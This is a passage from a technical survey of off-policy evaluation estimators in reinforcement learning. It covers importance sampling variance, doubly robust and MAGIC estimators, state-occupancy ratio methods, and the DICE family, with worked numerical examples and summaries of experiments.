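These averages come mostly from rare trajectories. After 10 steps, 62% of the logged trajectories have a weight of 0.006 or less, while the 5.5% with at least eight choices of action 1 carry 93% of the expected weight. After 50 steps, 99% of the expected weight belongs to trajectories with at least 40 choices of action 1, which the behaviour policy produces about once in 84,000 trajectories. A log of 1,000 trajectories will almost certainly contain none. The unbiased estimate will then usually be far too low, and rare, huge overestimates offset this on average.

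Weighted importance sampling prevents the huge overestimates but can't replace the trajectories missing from the data. Among 1,000 trajectories of 50 steps, the one closest to the target policy typically has about 36 choices of action 1. Each additional choice of action 1 multiplies a trajectory's weight by 9, so the one or few trajectories with the most such choices dominate the estimate. Their average return is about 6.4, between the behaviour policy's value of 4.5 and the target policy's 8.1.

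Discounting reduces the variance of the per-decision estimator, but often not enough to keep it bounded as T increases. The second moment of the estimator's term for step t is proportional to (γ² × 1.64)^t. At γ = 0.9 the factor in parentheses is 1.33, so the variance still grows without limit. The variance stays bounded only if the second moment of the one-step ratio is below 1/γ², which is 1.23 at γ = 0.9 and 1.02 at γ = 0.99. With the same behaviour policy, a target policy exceeds this limit if it chooses action 1 more than 74% of the time at γ = 0.9, or more than 57% of the time at γ = 0.99.

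### How much of the variance is avoidable

Li, Munos and Szepesvári (2014), in *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation*, compared importance sampling with the best any estimator could do. They began with a single choice among K actions, with no states. In this setting, the mean squared error of importance sampling is exactly (V_1 + V_2)/n, where V_1 is the average of the product of ρ² and the variance of the reward given the action, and V_2 is the variance of the product of ρ and the action's mean reward.

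A *regression estimator* can avoid the V_2 part. It averages the observed rewards of each action and weights these averages by the target policy's probabilities. With enough data, its error approaches V_1/n, which is also the limit of the *minimax* error, the smallest worst-case error that any estimator can achieve. Since V_2 can be arbitrarily larger than V_1, importance sampling can be arbitrarily worse than the best estimator. For example, suppose we want to estimate only the reward one step after the start of the two-state process. Action 1 always earns 1 and action 0 always earns 0, so V_1 = 0 and V_2 = 1.62 − 0.81 = 0.81. The regression estimator is exact once the log contains action 1, whereas importance sampling has a variance of 0.81/n.

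In small samples the regression estimator can be the worse of the two, because it assigns zero reward to any action missing from the log. Li and colleagues construct a case with K actions and (K−1)/2 observations in which its error is at least (K−1)/(2e) times the minimax error. They extend the analysis to decision processes with known transition probabilities by treating each possible trajectory as one action. K then grows exponentially with the horizon, so the guarantee for the regression estimator weakens.

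Some problems are exponentially hard for every method. In the "combination lock" of Li and colleagues, N states lie in a row, one action moves a step forward, and the other returns to the start. Only the last state can have a nonzero reward. The target policy always moves forward. If the behaviour policy chooses at random, an attempt to reach the last state succeeds with probability 2^−(N−1), or about one in a billion for N = 31. If no attempt succeeds, the log contains no information about that reward.

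### The doubly robust recursion

Jiang and Li reduce the variance by adding an approximate Q-function, Q̂, to per-decision importance sampling. Let V̂(s) be the average of Q̂(s, a) over the target policy's actions. The *step-wise doubly robust estimator* works backwards along each trajectory:

D_t = V̂(s_t) + ρ_t [ r_t + γ D_{t+1} − Q̂(s_t, a_t) ]

Here ρ_t is the one-step ratio at step t, and the average of D_0 over trajectories estimates J(π). Jiang and Li work with a fixed horizon, after which D is zero. For a discounted process cut off after T steps, the recursion can start from D_T = V̂(s_T) instead. Setting Q̂ to zero gives the per-decision estimator.

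A poor Q̂ does not bias the estimate, because its terms in D_t cancel on average. In a given state s_t, the average of ρ_t Q̂(s_t, a_t) over the logged action is Σ_a b(a | s_t) [π(a | s_t)/b(a | s_t)] Q̂(s_t, a) = V̂(s_t), which cancels the first term of D_t. This leaves the average of ρ_t (r_t + γ D_{t+1}), which is the true value of s_t if D_{t+1} is correct on average. Repeating the argument back to the start shows that D_0 is then correct on average too. With D_T = V̂(s_T), the only bias is γ^T times the average error of V̂ at the cut.

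The argument holds only if the behaviour probabilities are the true ones and Q̂ does not depend on the trajectories being averaged. Analysts can fit Q̂ by any method, including fitted Q-evaluation, on a separate part of the log. To avoid wasting data, Jiang and Li suggest splitting the log into k parts, computing the estimate on each part with a Q̂ fitted to the others, and averaging the k results.

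Given the history before step t, the variance of D_t has four components:

- the variance of the true value V(s_t), because the next state is random;
- the variance of ρ_t times the error of Q̂, because the logged action is random;
- the variance of the reward, multiplied by ρ_t²;
- the variance of D_{t+1}, multiplied by γ²ρ_t².

A perfect Q̂ removes only the variance due to the logged action. The variance from later states and rewards remains, multiplied by the square of the cumulative ratio. The two-state example has no such variance, so a perfect Q̂ gives exactly 8.1 from every trajectory. The table shows the variance of an estimate from one trajectory in that example; averaging over n independent trajectories divides it by n.

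| Estimate from one trajectory | Variance, T = 10 | Variance, T = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Return when running the target policy itself | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Trajectory importance sampling | 4,160 | 4.3 × 10^12 |
| Per-decision importance sampling | 307 | 3.5 × 10^7 |
| Doubly robust, every Q̂ value too high by 1 | 3.3 | 3.8 × 10^5 |
| Doubly robust, exact Q̂ | 0 | 0 |

An error of 1 in Q̂ is modest when the true values lie between 7.29 and 9.19. With that error, the doubly robust estimator has about a hundredth of the per-decision estimator's variance at 10 steps. The ratio is about the same at 50 steps, but the doubly robust estimator's variance is then far too large for its estimate to be useful. The fitted Q̂ alone would give an estimate of 9.1, which is off by only 1.

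Jiang and Li also prove that when the state is the entire history, so that trajectories never meet again after they separate, no unbiased estimator has lower variance than the doubly robust estimator with a perfect Q̂. This lower bound contains the squared cumulative ratios, so it can grow exponentially with the horizon, as noted in the first section. The problem is easier if different histories can lead to the same state, because one can pool the trajectories that pass through it.

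Jiang and Li tested the estimators on a simulated car that must climb a hill, using 5,000 trajectories of 100 steps and four target policies. With a suitable split of the data, the doubly robust estimator was more accurate than both weighted and unweighted per-decision importance sampling for all four policies. In a sailing simulation, weighted importance sampling did as well as the doubly robust estimator for two of the four policies.

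### Weighted doubly robust and MAGIC

*Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* rewrites the recursion as a sum, which shows where the variance comes from:

average of V̂(s_0) + Σ_i Σ_t γ^t w_t^i [ r_t + γ V̂(s_{t+1}) − Q̂(s_t, a_t) ]

The index i runs over trajectories, and the bracket is the temporal-difference error of Q̂. In the doubly robust estimator, w_t^i is the cumulative ratio ρ_{0:t} of trajectory i divided by n. The *weighted doubly robust* estimator instead divides this ratio by the sum of all trajectories' cumulative ratios at step t. As in weighted importance sampling, this introduces some bias but usually reduces the variance, and the estimator remains consistent if the cumulative ratios are bounded.

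If Q̂ is accurate, the average of V̂(s_0) alone may be a better estimate than one that adds a noisy correction. *MAGIC* (model and guided importance sampling combining) computes a series of partial estimates, each of which applies the correction up to some step j and uses V̂ afterwards. The series runs from the average of V̂(s_0) to the full weighted doubly robust estimate. MAGIC then averages the series, using the weights that minimize the estimated mean squared error of the result.

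This requires estimating the bias of each partial estimate without knowing the true value. Thomas and Brunskill estimate this bias as the distance from the partial estimate to a confidence interval around the weighted doubly robust estimate. With few trajectories the interval is wide, so the estimated bias is small and the method gives more weight to partial estimates with low variance. As the interval shrinks, the method relies less on a V̂ that is inconsistent with the data.

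The experiments in 2016 used a 4 × 4 grid and three small processes designed to show the strengths and weaknesses of the methods, with Q̂ computed from a fitted model of the process. The weighted doubly robust estimator had the lowest error of all the importance sampling methods, by more than a factor of ten on the grid. The model was more accurate than this estimator in a process it learned quickly, but in a process it could not represent, its error stopped falling as data accumulated while the estimator's error kept shrinking. MAGIC came close to the better of the two in both cases. It outperformed both when part of the state was hidden early in each trajectory, because it could use the importance-weighted correction for the early steps and the model for the later ones. The tests showed that blending could work, but the processes were too small to show how well it would work in realistic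 problems.

### Estimating a behaviour policy that is already known

Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that replacing the behaviour policy's true action probabilities with estimates from the same log often lowers the error of importance sampling.

Suppose that 56 of 100 logged trajectories in the two-state example happen to begin with action 1. The target policy reaches H after one step with probability 0.9. Importance sampling with the true ratio estimates this probability as 0.56 × 0.9/0.5 = 1.008. Replacing the true action probability of 0.5 with the observed frequency of 0.56 gives 0.56 × 0.9/0.56 = 0.9, which is exact. The estimated probabilities correct for the over-representation of action 1 in this log. Probabilities estimated from a different log would not correct for it, and in the grid experiments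 of Hanna and colleagues they gave a larger error than the true probabilities did.

For a single decision, importance sampling with the behaviour policy estimated from observed action frequencies is the same as the regression estimator of Li and colleagues. *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can be written as a doubly robust estimator whose Q̂ consists of the average observed rewards. Estimating the behaviour policy therefore introduces a fitted value function that the analyst doesn't have to specify.

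Hanna and colleagues also let the estimated policy depend on earlier states and actions, although the true policy depended only on the current state. With large samples, this reduced the error further. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for trajectory and per-decision importance sampling, the large-sample variance never rises, and can fall, as the estimated policy uses a longer history. Estimating the policy removes the part of the weighted return that varies with chance deviations in the logged actions, and a longer history captures more of these deviations. The doubly robust estimator benefits in the same way if Q̂ is wrong, but not if Q̂ is exact, because no such variation is left to remove.

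Estimating the behaviour policy from longer histories can bias the value estimate in small samples. In the two-state example, 10 steps allow 1,024 sequences of actions. If one estimates the behaviour policy from full histories, each sequence in the log receives a total weight equal to its probability under the target policy, and each missing sequence receives zero. The sequence consisting only of action 1 has a probability of 0.35 under the target policy, but there is a 38% chance that a log of 1,000 trajectories omits it. The true 10-step value is 4.96, and the absence of this sequence alone lowers the estimate by 1.9. Zhou and colleagues' bound on the small-sample error grows exponentially with the horizon and also increases with the length of the history. They recommend choosing the history length by weighing the estimated variance against a penalty for longer histories.

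These results assume that the model of the behaviour policy is correct, at least in the limit of large samples. If it is wrong, small errors multiply across steps, and *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) proves that the resulting bias can grow exponentially with the horizon. In the two-state example, an analyst who believes that the behaviour policy chooses action 1 with probability 0.475 instead of 0.5 gets an average one-step ratio of 1.043. Over 50 steps, the average weight is about 8 when it should be 1. Adding a Q-function offers some protection. In *Doubly-Robust Off-Policy Evaluation with Estimated Logging Policy* (2024), Lee and Paik fit the behaviour policy first, then choose the Q-function that minimises the large-sample variance, accounting for the error in the estimated policy. Their estimator is consistent if either the policy model or the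 Q-function model is correct.

Zhou and colleagues show that a longer history increases the large-sample variance of some estimators, those that weight each reward by the ratio of how often the two policies reach its state and action. This happens because, with the full history, the weight becomes the product of one-step ratios again.

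## Reweighting states instead of trajectories, 2017 to 2018

A trajectory weight corrects for every action taken so far, but in a Markov process the past affects a reward only through the current state and action. Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, therefore apply importance sampling to single steps. They weight each logged reward by how often the target policy visits that state relative to the behavior policy, times the ratio of the two policies' probabilities of taking the logged action there. They call the exponential growth of trajectory weights the "curse of horizon."

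The new weight is the occupancy ratio of the first section, written as a product:

w(s, a) = u(s) ρ(s, a), where u(s) = d_π(s)/ν(s) and ρ(s, a) = π(a | s)/b(a | s)

Here d_π(s) is the target policy's discounted occupancy of state s, and ν(s) is the fraction of logged steps in s. In the two-state example, the target policy spends 81% of its discounted time in H, and half of the logged steps are in H, so u(H) = 1.62 and, by the same calculation, u(L) = 0.38. Multiplying u(H) by the action ratio 1.8 gives 2.916, the weight of the pair (H, 1) in the earlier table. An analyst who knows the behaviour policy can compute the action ratio ρ, so only the *state ratio* u has to be estimated. The estimate of the normalised value is a weighted average of the logged rewards, Σ uρr / Σ uρ.

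State weights are averages of trajectory weights. The weight of a state-action pair at step t is the target policy's probability of being at that pair at step t, divided by the behaviour policy's. In *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) show that this weight equals the average cumulative ratio over all trajectories that the behaviour policy could produce and that reach the pair at step t.

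### Opposite policies, same states

Liu and colleagues illustrate the gain with an odd number of states arranged in a circle. One action moves a step clockwise and earns 1, and the other moves a step anticlockwise and earns 0. Suppose the behaviour policy moves clockwise 80% of the time and the target policy moves anticlockwise 80% of the time. By symmetry, both policies spend equal time in every state, so u(s) = 1 everywhere. The weight of a step is then its action ratio, which is 0.25 for a clockwise move and 4 for an anticlockwise one, however long the trajectory is.

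The target in this example is the average reward per step without discounting, which is 0.2. A later section covers the undiscounted case. With one trajectory of 10 steps, trajectory importance sampling has a variance of about 230, while weighting each step by its own action ratio has a variance of 0.001. With 20 steps, the first variance rises to about 17 million and the second falls to 0.0005. Normalising the trajectory weights does not remove the exponential growth. The state ratio is also 1 in the discounted case if the process is equally likely to start anywhere on the circle.

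Nearly identical policies can visit states with very different frequencies. Hallak and Mannor (2017), in *Consistent On-Line Off-Policy Evaluation*, describe a row of 100 states in which the behaviour policy moves left with probability 0.51 and the target policy moves right with probability 0.51. The ratios of the two policies' action probabilities are within about 4% of 1, yet the target policy spends about 50 times as much time in the rightmost state. Suppose each step in the right half earns a reward of 1, γ = 0.99, and the analyst fits a single constant as the value of every state. Temporal-difference learning then gives 11.92 with the behaviour policy's state frequencies and 88.08 with the target policy's.

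Hallak and Mannor wanted to correct these frequencies as each transition arrives. Their algorithm, COP-TD, multiplies the estimated ratio of the previous state by the action ratio and moves the estimate for the new state towards the product. It uses these estimates to weight updates of a value function rather than rewards. Gelada and Bellemare (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning by Bootstrapping the Covariate Shift*, describe the convergence proof as partial because it assumes that the target policy's transition matrix has a full set of real eigenvectors. Liu and colleagues knew of no other earlier method that estimated the state ratio, and thought that COP-TD would be hard to extend to continuous states.

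### The flow equation

The state ratio can be estimated without any data from the target policy because the discounted occupancy satisfies an equation of its own. By definition,

d_π(s′) = (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr_π(s_t = s′)

The term for t = 0 is (1−γ)d_0(s′). At every later step, the process must have arrived from some state s by some action a, so Pr_π(s_t = s′) is the sum of Pr_π(s_{t−1} = s) π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a) over s and a. Substituting this and taking out one factor of γ leaves the definition of d_π(s) inside the sum:

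d_π(s′) = (1−γ) d_0(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} d_π(s) π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a)

This is the *flow equation*. *DualDICE* (Nachum, Chow and colleagues, 2019) explains it as conservation of flow, meaning that what leaves a state must equal what enters it from the starting distribution or from other states. In the two-state example, the process starts in L and enters it with probability 0.1 from either state, so d_π(L) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, as before.

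To turn this into a condition on the ratio, replace d_π(s) by u(s)ν(s) and π(a | s) by ρ(s, a)b(a | s). The product ν(s) b(a | s) P(s′ | s, a) is the frequency of the transition (s, a, s′) in the log. In a log of long trajectories, each state occurs about as often as a next state as it does as a current state. Dividing by ν(s′) then gives

u(s′) = (1−γ) d_0(s′)/ν(s′) + γ E[ u(s) ρ(s, a) | s′ ]

This condition uses an average over logged transitions in place of the unknown transition law. It relates a state to its predecessors, whereas the Bellman equation relates a state to its successors.

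### Testing the condition with functions

The expectation is over the state-action pairs that led to s′. With many or continuous states, a given s′ usually occurs once in the log, so the analyst sees only one of its possible predecessors. Squaring the discrepancy at each transition would therefore also square the noise, as with least squares on the Bellman equation. Here, it would be hard to sample a second predecessor of the same state even with a simulator.

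Liu and colleagues avoid estimating the expectation separately for each state. They multiply the flow equation by a test function f(s′) and add over all s′, which gives a single number:

L(u, f) = γ E_ν[ u(s) ρ(s, a) f(s′) ] − E_ν[ u(s) f(s) ] + (1−γ) E[ f(s_0) ]

Every term is an ordinary average over logged transitions or starting states, so its noise shrinks as the log grows. If the log covers every state, L(u, f) is zero for all functions f only when u is the true state ratio. A constant f checks that u averages to 1 over the log. An f that equals 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere recovers the flow equation for that state. In the two-state example, using one such function per state gives

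0.405 (u(L) + u(H)) − 0.5 u(H) = 0

0.045 (u(L) + u(H)) − 0.5 u(L) + 0.1 = 0

and the solution is u(L) = 0.38 and u(H) = 1.62.

In larger problems, one chooses a class of candidate ratios and a *critic class* F of test functions, then solves

min_u max_{f in F} L(u, f)²

For each candidate u, the inner maximisation selects the test function that gives the largest violation. The outer minimisation then selects the candidate for which this largest violation is smallest. The candidates and test functions can both be neural networks trained against each other, as in generative adversarial networks, but such training can be unstable.

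Liu and colleagues wrote the loss in a slightly different form, which is valid only if the logged data follow the behaviour policy's discounted occupancy. They therefore sampled later steps of each trajectory less often. At γ = 0.99, step 400 counted about 2% as much as step 0. In 2020, Uehara and colleagues simplified the loss to the form above, which does not need this assumption and can weight all steps equally.

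### A closed form with a kernel

With a suitable critic class, the inner maximisation has an exact solution. A *kernel* k(s, s̄) measures how similar two states are. Weighted sums of the functions k(s, ·), and their limits, form a *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, and F is the set of functions in that space with norm at most 1. For the undiscounted case, Liu and colleagues prove that

max_{f in F} L(u, f)² = E[ Δ Δ̄ k(s′, s̄′) ], where Δ = u(s) ρ(s, a) − u(s′)

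The expectation is over two independent logged transitions, and bars mark the second one. In the proof, L(u, f) is the inner product of f with a fixed function g = E[Δ k(s′, ·)], because the value of f at s′ is the inner product of f with k(s′, ·). The largest inner product that a function of norm 1 can have with g is the norm of g, and the square of that norm is the double expectation.

The formula also covers discounting if one adds an artificial transition into each trajectory's starting state, with Δ = 1 − u(s_0), and samples it with probability 1−γ. The analyst then averages over pairs of logged transitions and fits u by gradient descent, without an inner maximisation. Pairs that end in similar states get the most weight, so the method can use transitions into neighbouring states instead of repeated visits to the same state.

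### Which test functions are enough

An accurate value estimate does not require a critic class that can detect every error in the ratio. Let f be the target policy's state value V. By the start-value identity, the last term of L(u, V) is (1−γ)J(π). By the Bellman equation, V(s) is the average of ρ(s, a)[r + γV(s′)] over the logged action, reward and next state, so the first two terms reduce to −E_ν[uρr]. Therefore

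L(u, V) = (1−γ) J(π) − E_ν[ u(s) ρ(s, a) r ]

The right-hand side equals the error in the normalised value. If F contains V and −V, this error is at most the largest value of L(u, f) over f in F, even if u is far from the true ratio. For example, setting u = 1 in the two-state example gives an estimate of 0.5 when the true value is 0.81, and L(1, V) is 0.31. Guaranteeing that u is accurate in every state requires a larger critic class, which must contain, for each state, the function that gives the expected discounted number of future visits to that state.

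Since V is unknown, the analyst has to choose a critic class broad enough that it likely contains V. With a kernel, V may have a norm B greater than 1, and the bound is then B times as large. The bound also assumes exact expectations. In a finite log, a broader class picks up more violations due to chance.

### Experiments in 2018

Liu and colleagues compared the method with trajectory-wise and per-decision weighted importance sampling on three simulated tasks. They measured mean squared error against the average reward of many trajectories run under the target policy.

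In the first task, a taxi carries passengers on a 5 × 5 grid, with 2,000 states. The target policy came from 1,000 iterations of a learning algorithm, and the behaviour policy was usually the one reached after 950. The discounted tests used 200 trajectories of 400 steps at γ = 0.99, except where one of these settings varied. The state-ratio method's error fell as trajectories grew longer, up to 1,500 steps, and the method remained accurate as γ increased from 0.95 towards 1. Both importance sampling methods became less accurate as trajectory length or γ increased. In the undiscounted version, the state-ratio method was almost as accurate as running the target policy and outperformed a fitted model of the process.

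The second task was balancing a pendulum, with continuous states and actions. Using a neural network for u, a Gaussian kernel and 150 trajectories of 1,000 steps, the method was generally more accurate than importance sampling. The third task was controlling traffic lights in a simulator, with no discounting. The method was consistently more accurate there, using 250 trajectories of 400 steps.

These tests are good evidence that state ratios can be learned and that they help at long horizons. They are weaker evidence of how the method ranks among all estimators, because Liu and colleagues did not compare it with fitted Q-evaluation or doubly robust estimators. The behaviour policies were also known exactly, and most were earlier versions of the target policy.

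### The variance that remains

In the two-state example, the second moment of w is

0.25 × (2.916² + 0.324² + 0.684² + 0.076²) ≈ 2.27

at every step. The second moment of a trajectory weight already exceeds this after two actions, at 2.69, and keeps growing exponentially. With state weights, longer trajectories therefore help instead of hurting. Suppose a single trajectory starts from the long-run state frequencies of the log, and we estimate J(π) as 10 times its average of wr, using the exact ratio. The variance is about 24 with 10 steps and 5 with 50, whereas per-decision importance sampling had variances of 307 and 3.5 × 10^7.

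At short horizons, state weights can give a higher variance than trajectory weights. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill construct a two-step process in which the variance is 0.23 with trajectory weights, 0.27 with per-decision weights and 0.32 with exact state weights. Replacing a weight with its conditional average reduces the variance of each step's term, but it can increase the covariance between the terms of different steps.

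For long horizons, they prove that the variance of the estimated total reward over T steps grows at most in proportion to T² if the state and action ratios are bounded. The variance of the average reward per step then stays bounded, but it need not shrink. In one of their examples, the first action leads permanently into one of two chains of states, only one of which earns rewards. The target policy always enters the rewarding chain, and the behaviour policy does so half the time. Every state in that chain has a ratio of 2, so a trajectory of any length yields an estimate of either twice the true value or zero.

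The bound on the state ratio can also fail badly. In the 31-state combination lock from the previous section, the state ratio is about a billion at the step when the target policy reaches the last state, which is as large as the trajectory weight.

### A single known policy and large action ratios

The method of Liu and colleagues requires knowing the probability that the behaviour policy chose each logged action. As Nachum and colleagues point out, it also assumes that a single policy produced the log and that this policy's choices depended only on the current state. Hospital records from hundreds of physicians meet neither requirement.

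Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Infinite-horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation with Multiple Behavior Policies*, relax the first two requirements for undiscounted rewards. They pool the data and treat them as if one mixed policy had produced them. In each state, the mixed policy's action probabilities are an average of the individual policies' probabilities, weighted by how often each policy's data visit that state. The analyst estimates these probabilities from the pooled data and need not know which policy produced which transition. Chen and colleagues prove that, even with a single known policy, using estimated probabilities does not increase the large-sample error of the state ratio and can reduce it. Hanna and colleagues had found much the same for trajectory weights.

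The action ratios can also be large. If the behaviour policy in the two-state example chose action 1 only 1% of the time, the action ratio for that action would be 90 and the state ratio of H would be 81, so the pair (H, 1) would have a weight of 7,290. Large action ratios cause problems in both the final average and the loss used to fit u. Nachum and colleagues warn that the variance of these ratios can disrupt the gradient-based search for u. Later methods directly estimate w(s, a), which removes the action ratios from the loss, but a pair that is rare in the log and common under the target policy still has a large weight.

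## Estimating occupancy ratios without knowing the behaviour policy, from 2019

The state-ratio method needs the behaviour policy's action probabilities, b(a | s). Estimating w(s, a) directly for state-action pairs avoids this. For pairs, the flow equation is

ν(s′, a′) w(s′, a′) = π(a′ | s′) [ (1−γ) d_0(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} ν(s, a) w(s, a) P(s′ | s, a) ]

and b does not appear in it. The log provides the pairs (s, a) and the next states s′, and the analyst computes the probabilities of a′ from the target policy. The data can therefore come from any number of unknown policies. The methods below differ in how they search for a function w that satisfies this equation.

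### DualDICE

Nachum and colleagues begin with a problem in one variable. If m is positive, ½mx² − nx is smallest at x = n/m. Setting m = ν(s, a) and n = d_π(s, a) for each pair, and adding over pairs, gives an objective whose solution is the occupancy ratio:

min_x ½ E_ν[ x(s, a)² ] − Σ d_π(s, a) x(s, a)

The first term is an average over the log. The second is an average over the target policy's occupancy, from which the analyst has no samples. A change of variables gets around this. Treat x as if it were a reward, and let v be the target policy's Q-function for that reward:

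x(s, a) = v(s, a) − γ E[ v(s′, π) | s, a ]

The average of x under d_π is then the normalised value of the target policy for the reward x. By the start-value identity, this equals (1−γ) E[v(s_0, π)], so the objective becomes

min_v ½ E_ν[ ( v(s, a) − γ E[v(s′, π) | s, a] )² ] − (1−γ) E[ v(s_0, π) ]

It now requires only logged transitions and starting states. The solution v is the Q-function that the target policy would have if the reward were w, so w(s, a) = v(s, a) − γE[v(s′, π) | s, a]. In the two-state example, v ranges from 20.5 to 25.2 and w from 0.08 to 2.9. The ratios are therefore small differences between large numbers, and v grows as γ approaches 1.

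The squared term causes the same bias as least squares on the Bellman equation, because the log usually contains only one next state for a given pair. Nachum and colleagues remove the square with the identity

½x² = max_z ( xz − ½z² )

where the maximum is at z = x. Applying it to every pair, with a function z(s, a) that holds the maximisers, gives a *saddle-point problem*, in which one function minimises an objective and another maximises it:

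min_v max_z E_ν[ z(s, a) ( v(s, a) − γ v(s′, π) ) − ½ z(s, a)² ] − (1−γ) E[ v(s_0, π) ]

The next state now appears only linearly, so a single sample gives an unbiased estimate of the objective and its gradients. Since z depends on s and a but not on s′, it cannot fit the noise in the next state. For any v, the best z is v(s, a) − γE[v(s′, π) | s, a], so at the solution z = w. The value estimate is the average of z times the reward. Rewards enter only in this step, so one fitted ratio is enough to evaluate the policy under any reward function.

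The method, called DualDICE, also works with other convex functions in place of ½x². Nachum and colleagues tried |x|^p/p with five values of p from 1.25 to 4 on a small navigation task. The error was lowest at p = 1.5, rather than at the natural choice of p = 2, so they used p = 1.5 in their larger tests.

The 2019 experiments compared DualDICE mainly with weighted per-decision importance sampling and a temporal-difference method that estimates ratios using action probabilities. Fitted Q-evaluation was not a main baseline. On the taxi task of the previous section, where each ratio could be computed exactly, DualDICE and the temporal-difference method were about equally accurate. With neural networks, DualDICE gave stable and fairly accurate estimates for balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole) and for moving a jointed arm to a target (Reacher). The temporal-difference method had high variance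 on Cartpole and learned nothing useful on Reacher, and it did worse when the behaviour policy had to be estimated. DualDICE's advantage in these tests therefore came from being easier to train.

### Minimax weight learning and minimax Q-function learning

Uehara and colleagues reach the ratio by a shorter route. An accurate value estimate requires only that E_ν[w r] equal (1−γ) E[Q(s_0, π)]. By the Bellman equation, r can be replaced in this average by Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, π). Since Q is unknown, *minimax weight learning* (MWL) imposes the resulting equation for every function f in a critic class F. Its loss is

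L_w(w, f) = γ E_ν[ w(s, a) f(s′, π) ] − E_ν[ w(s, a) f(s, a) ] + (1−γ) E[ f(s_0, π) ]

and the estimate of w minimises the largest value of L_w(w, f)² over F. This is the loss of the state-ratio method with functions of state-action pairs and without action ratios. For any candidate w, L_w(w, Q) is exactly the error in the normalised value.

*Minimax Q-function learning* (MQL) swaps the roles. It searches for a Q-function q, and uses a class G of candidate ratios as the critics:

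L_q(q, g) = E_ν[ g(s, a) ( r + γ q(s′, π) − q(s, a) ) ]

This is a weighted average of temporal-difference errors. If g is the true ratio w, the average of w times the reward is the normalised value, and by the flow equation the average of w(s, a)[q(s, a) − γq(s′, π)] is (1−γ) E[q(s_0, π)]. Hence L_q(q, w) is the error from using q to estimate the normalised value.

Both methods therefore have the same kind of error bound. If the critic class contains the right function, the error in the normalised value is at most the largest absolute loss over that class. The bound still holds if the right function is outside the class but is a weighted average of critics in it, because the loss is linear in the critic.

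| | MWL | MQL |
|---|---|---|
| Function fitted | Occupancy ratio | Q-function |
| Estimate of the normalised value | E_ν[ w r ] | (1−γ) E[ q(s_0, π) ] |
| Critics, or their weighted averages, must include | The true Q-function | The true occupancy ratio |
| Sufficient condition on the fitted class | Contains the true ratio | Contains the true Q-function |

Neither method requires Bellman completeness, but each needs suitable classes for both the fitted function and the critic. The condition on the fitted class is sufficient but not always necessary. If the only critic in MWL is the true Q-function, a constant weight can give the right value. In the two-state example, this constant is 0.81/0.5 = 1.62. Likewise, if the only critic in MQL is the true ratio, the constant function q = 8.1 is enough.

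Both losses, like the state-ratio loss, have a closed-form maximum when the critic class is kernel-based. Uehara and colleagues tested the methods on Cartpole, using such critics and neural networks for the fitted functions. MQL had lower error than MWL, DualDICE and the state-ratio method with an estimated behaviour policy. Uehara and colleagues caution that the methods are hard to compare directly because their function classes must meet different requirements.

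### With one linear class, both methods become LSTDQ

Suppose the fitted functions and the critics are all weighted sums of the same features φ(s, a). Let A and b be the matrix and vector from LSTDQ, and let φ_0 be the average of φ(s_0, π) over starting states. For MWL, write w = φᵀα and f = φᵀβ. The loss is then

L_w = [ (1−γ) φ_0 − Aᵀα ]ᵀ β

It is zero for every β only if Aᵀα = (1−γ) φ_0. If A is invertible, the estimate of the normalised value is

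E_ν[ w r ] = αᵀb = (1−γ) φ_0ᵀ A⁻¹ b

In the linear case of MQL, q = φᵀθ and g = φᵀβ. The loss is βᵀ(b − Aθ), which is zero for every β only if θ = A⁻¹b. This is the LSTDQ solution, and its value estimate, (1−γ) φ_0ᵀθ, is the same as above. The same argument holds when averages over the log replace the expectations.

Because of this equivalence, LSTDQ's value estimate is exact with unlimited data and an invertible A if the features can represent either the Q-function or the occupancy ratio. For instance, if w is the only feature in the two-state example, the fitted Q-function is about 13w. This gives 37.9 for the pair (H, 1), where the true value is 9.19, but its average at the start is still the correct 8.1.

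Fitting the ratio can also give a more accurate estimate than using its true value. With a separate parameter for each state-action pair, MWL gives exactly 8.1 from any log of the two-state process that contains all four pairs, whereas the estimate weighted by the true ratios had a variance of about 150/n. Like an estimated behaviour policy, the fitted weights correct for chance imbalances in the log. Uehara and colleagues prove that in finite processes both MWL and MQL reach the lowest possible large-sample variance, and that the state-ratio method does not. MWL was also much more accurate than the state-ratio method on the taxi task, though Uehara and colleagues note that known action ratios may still help when data are scarce.

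### GenDICE and GradientDICE

DualDICE's change of variables fails when γ = 1, because v would then be an infinite sum. In *GenDICE*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2020) instead minimise a divergence between the two sides of the flow equation, which works with or without discounting. At γ = 1 the equation holds for any multiple of w, including zero, so they add the penalty (λ/2)(E_ν[w] − 1)². They prove that any positive λ leads to the true ratio, so it need not be raised during training.

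In their tests, DualDICE became unstable as γ rose from 0.95 towards 1, but GenDICE did not. GenDICE was also more accurate on Reacher and on a simulated running robot. Without the penalty, undiscounted training drifted to the trivial solution.

The theory behind GenDICE requires weights that are never negative. A network can ensure this by squaring its output, but the saddle-point problem then loses the convex-concave form that makes gradient methods converge. *GradientDICE* (Zhang, Liu and Whiteson, 2020) gives an example with one state and two equally likely actions. Both true ratios are 1, but the GenDICE gradient also vanishes at a point where both weights are 0, so training can stop there. GradientDICE measures the violation of the flow equation by a weighted squared distance, which does not require nonnegative weights. It provably converges with linear features and suitable step sizes.

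On a 13-state chain, GradientDICE finished with a smaller ratio error than GenDICE at four of six discount factors with a table of weights, and at five of six with linear features. Its learning curves were smoother throughout. On Reacher, the two methods ended with similar errors, while DualDICE was more stable than either but learned more slowly. Each method used the learning rate that gave the smallest error against the true answer, which an analyst would not know.

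### One Lagrangian for the whole family

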